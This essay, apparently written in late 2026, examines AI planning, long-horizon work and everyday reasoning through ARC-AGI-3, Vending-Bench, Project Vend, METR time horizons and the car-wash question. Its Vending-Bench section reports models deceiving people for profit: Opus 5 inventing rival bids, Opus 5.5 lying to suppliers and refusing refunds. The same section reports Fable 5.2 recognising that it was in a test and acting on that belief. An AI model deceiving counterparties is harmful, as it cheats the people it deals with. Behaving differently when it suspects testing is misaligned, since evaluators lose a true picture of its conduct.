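| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

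OpenAI had already explained the mechanism in July. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier reasoning after every move and had to interpret the game afresh. It could still see its past moves with brief notes, but in a long game the oldest moves disappeared as well. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

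This explanation fits the odd result in the table, where Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. With reasoning switched off, a model has to work things out in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. With low effort, it may do some of that work in private and then lose it. ARC Prize doesn't give this explanation for the result.

The adapter contains no strategy for any of the games, no explanation of what the coloured shapes mean, and no instructions about which move to make. The model does the planning, and the software supplies the memory that lets a plan carry over from one move to the next. A person who forgot their reasoning every few seconds would also play badly, and they would still be doing their own planning if they used a notebook to remember it.

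Other harnesses contribute some of the thinking. Early in 2026, the foundation hired researchers to study three of the games and then build harnesses. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. People had built strategies into the software that worked for some games but not others. This is why the foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

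The 99.9% is probably the better guide to what an AI system can do in use, because OpenAI's products keep a model's reasoning in the same way. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. Neither number measures planning ability alone, since even the Standard harness supplies some memory. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, which is short enough for a condensed record to work, so the adapter can also hide the inability to store memories that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

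With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Astra's notes contained a shorthand for the objects, the rules and the next steps. In another test, where it could write and run code, it built a small library of tools for one maze game, with separate programs for finding a route, fighting guards and predicting where patrols would go.

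### Planning or finding out the rules

The low scores of early 2026 could have come from poor planning, failure to work out the rules, or failure to identify what was on the screen. These causes are hard to separate in the games. A model that runs into the same wall twenty times may have a bad plan, or it may not have identified the wall as an obstacle.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that perception is the main problem. The official harness sends the screen to a model as a grid of numbers, which makes it hard to tell what is next to what. Banwait, an independent researcher, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms and counted its actions:

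- With the grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed.
- With a picture, it needed 12 to 24.
- With a picture and a description of the layout, it needed 12.
- When it could also write programs to search for a route, it needed 6, while people need about 10.

The differences are large, but they come from a single trial on one level. The ARC Prize Foundation draws the opposite conclusion about perception from the harness that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1%. It argues that if a model can win a game with the same input and the right strategy, the input can't be what holds it back. But the result shows only that the input was adequate for that game, and the strategy may have told the model what to look for.

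Banwait's other results also weaken the case for perception. He built a system around an openly available model and gave it a program that describes the shapes on the screen and how they relate. Adding these descriptions raised the system's score on the public games from 59.4% to 63.5%. The gain was modest, so most of the system's success must have come from something else, such as testing ideas by writing code.

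His most informative experiment used a harder level of the same game. Given only the picture, Gemini used up all its actions on objects that did nothing. When Banwait told it what each object was for and how the game worked, it solved the level in six actions. He counts this as evidence that perception was the problem, but he had also told the model the rules, which nobody could work out from a single picture. He had more or less turned the game into a formal planning problem, which Gemini was already good at solving. Similarly, ARC Prize noticed that once recent models understand how a game works, they generally carry out a solution about as efficiently as people do.

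In early 2026, models' weakness was therefore mostly in discovering and remembering rules and goals, and less in planning once these were known. Ordinary life requires both. Someone who has just moved to a town has to find out that the recycling centre closes on Wednesdays before they can plan a trip there.

### What this means for the three views

The claim that language models are permanently unable to plan is no longer tenable, at least for formal problems and short games. Someone who agreed with Kambhampati's group in 2024 could reply that the group was right about the models of the time, which only predicted text, and that GPT-5 and its successors are a different kind of system because reinforcement learning taught them to reason before answering. That is a fair defence of the original finding, but it doesn't support the strong form of the hypothetical, because developers found a way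 around the limit within about a year.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was excellent at formal planning but very poor at unfamiliar games, so "planning" evidently covers abilities that can differ widely within the same model. This gives some support to the view that intelligence is many separate abilities. But that view also allowed that planning could stall while knowledge kept improving, and neither kind of planning stalled.

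The other two views disagree about why the scores rose. If one general ability drives most progress, better reasoning in mathematics and code should help with unfamiliar games. When Opus 5 took the lead in July, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited the model's stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which looks like a mathematical skill carrying over to a new task. The official games were deliberately made different from the public ones, so a laboratory couldn't simply have trained its model on the answers.

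The official scores were very low at first, then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, which is also what we would expect if each skill has to be trained for. The fast progress in formal planning fits this view too. Developers could have generated small puzzle games for practice, much as they can generate formal problems.

The foundation believes that AI models have been trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the series' earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned using the tests' colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. Something similar could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September.

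However, the sharp rise is weaker evidence for targeted training than it appears, because the harness had kept scores below what the models could do. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any retraining, so it already had some ability to play unfamiliar games. Nobody knows how much of that ability came from practice at similar games.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a large model, one with puzzle games in its reinforcement learning and one without, then test both on new games. The small carry-over experiments with simulated houses and shops used this method, and most found little benefit outside the environment the model had trained in. Only the laboratories could run this experiment on a model of Astra's size.

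## Can models keep a long job on course?

Most people would find it easier to run a small shop than to work out how to restack 477 blocks. Each decision in the shop is simple, but the job has difficulties that a formal planning problem lacks. The goal is vague, since "make a profit" doesn't specify whether to sell crisps or phone chargers. The shopkeeper finds things out late, such as when a delivery fails to turn up or nobody buys the new lemonade, and also has to remember in October what a supplier promised in June.

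Mistakes have different consequences too. One illegal action ruins a formal plan, but a shop can survive a bad order if its owner notices and puts it right. Suppose a system that is on course goes astray at 1% of steps, and that once astray it recovers with probability r at each step. In the long run, the share of its time that it spends on course is

r / (0.01 + r)

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going off course at each step of a long job. If it then has a 10% chance at each step of noticing the mistake and recovering, it will be on course about 91% of the time. If that chance is 0.1%, it will be on course only about 9% of the time, and halving the rate of mistakes raises that to just 17%. Over a long job, noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them.

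### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up, built a simulated vending business to test AI models on long jobs. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model failed in some runs, misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. In one case, Claude tried to call the FBI about the vending machine's $2 daily fee.

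Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. Some suppliers try to cheat, trusted ones can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model needs the tools it has for taking notes and setting reminders. The score is the final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs.

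The best balance roughly tripled between Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon a year later. The figure for Carbon comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' results by the Chinese outlet 新智元.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
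| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 is too small to be meaningful, since Andon Labs gives margins of error of more than $1,000 for both. The overall rise is clear, and these models no longer go bankrupt or lose track of the task halfway through the year. Andon Labs notes that the best ones use their tools steadily to the end and are good at finding low prices.

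Models still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 over the year, or about $170 a day. Gemini 4 Carbon made about $44 a day. No group of people played through the year to produce the $63,000 estimate. In September 2026, the record was rising by $822 a month on Andon Labs' straight-line fit, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But an ordinary adult with no experience of wholesale buying might also fall far short of it.

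A newer model doesn't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from 24 September in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had. If one general ability drove results on every task, we would expect fewer such reversals.

Some of the differences between models may come from how willing they are to cheat. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented rival bids when it negotiated with suppliers. In six runs of a version with competing machines, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. A low balance could therefore mean that a model refused to cheat. But this can't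 explain all the differences. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused refunds but still made less than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, made more than either.

Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of an AI that knows a great deal but plans badly. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, the model recognised that it was in a test and recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a measure of how far demand falls when the price rises. Few human shopkeepers know that much about their customers. But Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. It finished twelfth with $9,628.

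Fable 5.2's poor result is harder to interpret because the model suspected it was being tested. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and treated customer complaints as test questions. A model that believes its surroundings aren't real may run the business differently. Andon Labs thought Fable 5.2's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result, so the model probably also has some weakness at running the business.

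### Shops with real customers

Customers and suppliers in a simulation do only what the developers allowed for. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a model in charge of a real shop in Project Vend, which began in 2025. Anthropic argued that a model's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human help, and that a small business in its office was a good first test.

Willison's *Project Vend* describes an arrangement in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

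Claudius found products, set prices and sold things, but it also made mistakes few adults would make. Toner recounts that someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it replied that it would consider the offer. It sometimes invented the address of its payment account, so customers' money couldn't reach it. When employees asked for cubes of tungsten, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It once told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

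Later phases added a second AI agent as chief executive. A human also briefly held that post after a manipulated election. In a similar trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran the kiosk and another supervised it. Futurism reports that the agents began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The supervisor had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper and evidently couldn't prevent this.

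The early shops ran on much weaker models than those now at the top of the vending table, so these stories don't show that simulated results are worthless. Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, gives a more recent comparison. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, received a $100,000 budget and a company credit card. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews and arranged for rubbish collection and a security system. Claudius would probably have failed at several of these tasks.

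Luna was less successful at managing people. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the problem continued for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. In July, another employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue". Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

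By mid-September the shop had made sales but no profit. This is weak evidence about Luna's ability, since the rent is $7,500 a month and many shops run by people also lose money in their first six months. Luna's handling of the lateness is better evidence, because most adults would notice that someone kept arriving late and would remember that they had written a rule about it.

### What a time horizon measures

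METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. People do each task first, and the time they take is the task's length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Because task length is based on human working time, a model with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task in one hour.

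A simple curve shows how the two levels are related. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, a model succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. Someone who hands over a week's work and expects to get it back finished needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

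METR's 50% horizons have risen very fast. In its January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase in a year.

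Long horizon estimates are much less certain than short ones. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. This is because one lucky success can more than double a long estimate on the curve. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection are ten that take people 16 hours each. With k equal to 1, a model that solves eight of them has a horizon of 64 hours, and a model that solves nine has a horizon of 144 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but its full title still says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

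The tasks METR can use are a second problem, because those that a program can mark are also the easiest to train for. The November update therefore also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

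Models did best where a program can check the work, which is what we should expect if each skill has to be trained for. They couldn't design a useful test for METR, but neither could an ordinary adult, so this doesn't show that models are less capable than ordinary adults. It shows that a model can have expert knowledge of AI research and still lack an expert's sense of which questions are worth asking.

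In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the horizons are badly misleading about real work. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that tests tend to use neat tasks, while real work is messier, even in computer science.

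This is a serious objection, since OpenAI's staff have good reason to make the models work and know how to use them. But such data could hide some of a better model's improvement, because people may give it vaguer jobs of the same length. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading "a working week" as a week of any job, but weaker evidence that the models have nearly stopped improving at long work.

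### Finished work and partial credit

The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects of the kind clients pay for online, and counts a project as a success only if the result would satisfy the client. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) said that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. At about the same time, METR's horizon for the leading models was many hours long.

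The standard of success explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. Suppose a client has ten requirements, and a system meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, the system scores 90% on average. But it meets all ten in only about 35% of projects, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. With thirty requirements, it meets them all in about 4%. Missing one requirement can make the work nearly useless to the client, as when an otherwise excellent animated advert arrives without the sound they ordered.

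The same distinction affects tests in which a model controls a machine. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test from November 2026 in which language models wrote code to direct a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including credit for unfinished work. It fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The gap here is modest, so partial credit doesn't always raise a score as much as in the invented example.

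Failure at more than 95% of projects also doesn't mean that an ordinary adult would do better. Freelancers are specialists, and most adults can't produce an architectural drawing or an animated film. The projects require both knowing how to do the work and making all the parts fit together, and a low success rate doesn't show how much of the failure comes from lacking each.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

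If models are weak at long jobs, how soon that changes depends partly on how they improve. MIT FutureTech contrasts two patterns. In "crashing waves", AI goes from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a "rising tide", success increases gradually across many tasks. METR's results suggested crashing waves, and the MIT researchers wanted to know whether the same pattern held across the whole economy.

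The steepness k in the earlier formula quantifies the contrast. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every four months, and it now succeeds at a task 10% of the time. If k is 1, its success rate reaches 90% in just over two years. If k is 0.25, this takes more than eight years, although the horizon grows just as fast. In the first case, a worker might see AI fail at a task for years and then take it over almost at once. In the second, AI would be fairly useful for a long time before it became reliable.

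Across thousands of real work tasks, the researchers found that capabilities were improving quickly but smoothly, which suggests that waves of sudden progress are the exception. This may not apply to planning. The average across many tasks can rise smoothly even if each task jumps from failure to success, as long as the jumps happen at different times. Jobs that last for months could also be among the exceptions, and MIT FutureTech itself lists long-term planning among the things that AI still struggles with.

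If surges are typical, an AI could know more than any human and still be hopeless at long jobs. It might then improve abruptly, and its failures the year before would give little warning. If a rising tide is typical, planning should improve alongside other kinds of work, so an extreme gap between knowledge and planning is less likely. A moderate gap could still last for many years, because progress from fairly reliable to reliable would be slow. Ability keeps improving in both patterns, so neither supports a permanent gap.

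### Weak planning or missing memory

The remaining failures could mean that models are bad at deciding what to do next, or that they decide well enough but lack something a person in the same job would have, such as a memory of last month, knowledge of the workplace's unwritten rules, or a clear view of the screen. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply once the harness let a model keep its earlier reasoning, so these gaps may be easier to fix than poor decision-making.

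Luna's attendance policy fits the second explanation, because Luna made a sensible recommendation once it had looked for the policy and considered whether the employee was still a good fit. Toner gives an example of how problems with perception and control can undermine even a good plan. In the AI Village, a project that lets models use computers to pursue a goal, Gemini had to sell merchandise online. It complained in a blog post that the publish button didn't respond, but the button worked and Gemini was failing to click it.

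Better software can fix some problems of this sort. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra controlled real robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. When researchers gave the same model tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it went from succeeding in five of ten attempts to succeeding in all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the change in speed is hard to explain by chance.

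Other failures don't fit this explanation. Claudius could have looked up the price of tungsten, because it had a web search tool. In July, Luna had the information that the shop had opened 91 minutes late, but didn't treat it as a problem. In the original vending test, Petersson found no clear connection between when a model broke down and when its context window filled up, the point at which it can't take in more text without losing some. He concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. That goes a little too far, because a model can overlook an old order long before its context window is full, but his finding does rule out the simplest version of the memory explanation.

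Luna may have been lenient because developers train chatbots to be agreeable, which can make them poor employers or hagglers. A model might be able to describe exactly what a strict manager would do and still reply "no stress, get here safe", as Luna did. Better memory or planning wouldn't fix this.

Planning and memory overlap in practice. Running a shop well includes deciding what to write down, when to check it and which promises to follow up. Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same tools for notes and reminders, but average balances for models released within a few months of each other range from $5,422 for Fable 5.1 to $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon. At least some of that difference must come from how well the models use those tools.

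## Do models fail at everyday tasks?

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, which would have left the dirty car at home. His post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

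Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each of the 53 models had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose driving. When Opper repeated the question ten times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Repeating the question matters because a model that is right half the time can easily pass a single run, but has only one chance in 1,024 of passing ten in a row.

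Some right answers were based on absurd reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Opper also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Of the 53 models, 46 did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because 71.5% is a share of individuals, most of whom would presumably give the same answer again, while GPT-5's 70% is a share of one model's attempts. Some participants may have tapped a button without reading, but random tapping could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of participants did it. Probably a fair number of people read the question and still answered wrongly.

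### Unused knowledge, an unclear question or a habit

Opper recommends its own product as a fix for such failures, so it has an interest in making them look serious. Academic researchers have since found similar failures, but they disagree about the cause.

One explanation is that models know a car has to be at the car wash but don't use that knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the request in 44% of cases.

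When Wu and colleagues asked again without the misleading task, the models could often supply the relevant fact, which supports the idea that the models had the knowledge. But the researchers ran this check on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about cases where a model noticed nothing.

Other people blame the question, which doesn't specify where the car is. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what the user wants. She adds that anyone who is trying to get a wrong answer can get one from a person too. Ambiguity may explain some of the people who chose walking, but it doesn't fit most of the models' answers. They justified walking by the short distance and the saved fuel, and not by supposing that the car was already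 there. (Claude Opus 4.5 may be an exception, since it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through.)

A third explanation is habit. Most questions about whether to walk or drive depend on the distance, so a model may have learned to answer "walk" whenever the distance is short. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, measured this in seven openly available models, for which they could read off the probability of each answer. They calculated

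s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, so a positive s means that the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the car as essential would have a negative s for the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models showed roughly this pattern:

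s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is negative and about the same at every distance. Suppose s for the coffee shop is 5 at 100 metres and 0 at two kilometres, and δ is −3. For the car wash, s is then 2 at 100 metres, which means an 88% chance of "walk", and −3 at two kilometres, which means a 5% chance. The need for the car therefore shifts the answer towards driving, but the distance still largely determines it. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and three kilometres.

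The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others'. It was right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Opper's test, which used a different procedure, the same model was right only once in ten tries.

The text around the question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs when given only a short instruction on how to reason. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in six of 20 runs with one prompt and in none with another. A single published success rate for this question is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do in a particular app.

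### Removing the catch

A model that answers "drive" may have understood that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving in any question about cars. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also asked questions without the catch. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, should walk. They then calculated

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the catch applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the catch has been removed. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every ordinary trick question right, but its S is zero.

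Their main test has 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The table shows results for five of the ten models, tested in July 2026, and for the people who checked the questions.

| | Cautious when the catch applies | Cautious when it doesn't | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
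| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models found a nonexistent catch more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one, so it would have ranked first on an ordinary trick-question test, but it came fourth on S. The comparison favours people because it included only questions for which at least four of the five human raters agreed on the answer.

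Models did much worse on questions like the original, in which an object has to come along. They chose the right action only 73% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. When the task was to get a car's tyres replaced at a shop across the street, models correctly recommended driving 46% of the time on average. People scored at least 80% on every one of these questions because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the models' errors, since the raters agreed on what the questions meant. This is good evidence that these models had a real but narrow gap in everyday competence, though newer models have since replaced them.

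Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says that the models that fail are usually small or have their "thinking" switched off. He may be right about reasoning built in by training, but telling a model to think step by step barely changed its S, and asking it to list the conditions for success didn't help either. Li and colleagues had planned formal tests of 12 combinations of prompt and model, and only one produced a clear improvement, which was small. Wu and colleagues report that prompts did substantially narrow the gap in their test. But all their requests contain a catch, so a prompt that made a model look for a catch in every request, even where there was none, would also have raised its score.

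### Tests with a human score

SimpleBench covers a much wider range of everyday reasoning than the car-wash test, which is a single question. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover topics such as how objects move, how long things take and how people behave. Its makers keep most of the questions private. According to Freethink, models typically answer one group of questions as if objects would stay on a plate with nothing holding them in place. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Some models, such as GPT-4o mini at 10.7%, have scored lower because the wrong answers are tempting.

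SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human average of 83.7%. In November 2026, its introduction still said that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. That text is probably out of date, because Fable reached this score in June, as Doroshenko reported at the time. Tabbit, a browser company, gives higher scores on its page *SimpleBench* (2026). It took them from a copy of the leaderboard made on 8 September and warns that it couldn't recheck them.

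| Model | Score | Date of leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |
| People | 83.7% | |

It would be premature to conclude that Fable 5.1 has overtaken people. Only nine people took the test, and each answered 25 questions, which makes about 225 answers. For a success rate p measured on n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

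1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is about five percentage points. The true margin is larger, because people differ from one another and nine is a tiny sample. In an early description of the project, its creator, Philip, wrote that people could score 90% or more. The best models are therefore about level with people on these questions, and nobody can say precisely who is ahead.

In the spring of 2026, the gap between models and people was much clearer in reading a clock with hands. On the ClockBench test, the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rules for reading a clock are simple, and a model can recite them, so the difficulty is probably in seeing exactly where the hands point. The results on image puzzles also suggested that visual reasoning may be a separate ability. Models did better on OSWorld, which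 tests them on tasks on an ordinary computer. Their success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, less than six points below people's, according to the same report.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A model's reasoning can be unstable even when its average score is high. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a puzzle they named after *Alice in Wonderland*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

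Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions of the puzzle that differed only in the numbers, all of them seven or less. Someone who understands the puzzle should find every version equally easy. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never, over 60 tries each. Anyone who had tried only one of these two would have concluded that the model could or couldn't solve the puzzle depending on which one they picked.

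The models had trouble recognising that the brother's sisters include Alice. The failures didn't come from an inability to add or understand families. When given the same information about Alice but asked how many girls there were in total, a question with the same answer, the models were right whatever the numbers were.

These results are out of date for today's best models. The newest systems in the study were early reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which did better on average but still varied a lot from one version to another. The method is still useful, though, because changing the numbers is an easy way to test whether a model has learned a procedure or a set of answers.

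### Butter and dishes

Many everyday tasks are physical. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers could make a computer play draughts as well as an adult but couldn't give a robot the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to develop sight and movement, so people see and move without effort, even though both are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard even when it requires little computation.

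Moravec's paradox fits household robots fairly well, since Stanford HAI found that they succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. It is less reliable as a general law, because people tend to quote the examples that fit, such as arithmetic and walking, and forget tasks that are now easy for both people and machines, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. The shortage of training data about the physical world is an alternative to Moravec's explanation.

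A robot can fail at a chore because of poor planning or poor physical control. Butter-Bench, a test that Andon Labs released in October 2025, separates these two problems better than most tests. A language model decides what a robot vacuum cleaner should do, and other software handles the details of driving. The chores are parts of a request to pass the butter, such as finding the right package and waiting until the person has taken it. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. Models had the most trouble with multi-stage routes and social understanding, so the robot's hardware doesn't fully explain their failures.

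That gap was far wider than the one on SimpleBench at about the same time. It may have shrunk since, because the models are from 2025 and better controls can make a large difference, as they did when Astra had to stand bottles upright. But Butter-Bench gives a reason not to assume that a model that answers questions about everyday life well could also cope with it.

### Better models or patched examples

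Danilevsky says nobody can reproduce the car-wash failure any more because the example is on Reddit and "it's been learned". If developers remove failures only by training on published examples, everyday competence improves very slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of everyday mistake and 20 become famous each year. Fixing all 20 would still leave 98% of the kinds untouched after a year, but anyone who retried only the famous examples would find them all fixed.

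Such patching can be effective. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of the Alice puzzle, it went from never solving the puzzle to solving all versions of it well. If models have been patched for the car wash question, the tyre question suggests that the fix hasn't carried over reliably, even to a very similar errand.

But patching can't explain everything. Opper's results came only four days after Kévin's post, too soon to have trained a new model on the question, yet five models answered correctly every time. The repair shop version was older, so some models may have been trained on it. Scores on SimpleBench, whose questions are mostly private, roughly doubled, which is stronger evidence of general improvement. Developers could still have trained models on many similar trick questions, which would be a broader kind of patching.

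General ability doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, fairly old model, passed all ten car-wash runs, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro passed four. Perhaps the smaller model just tended to recommend driving, like GPT-OSS-120B. Asking it about the gift card could have tested this.

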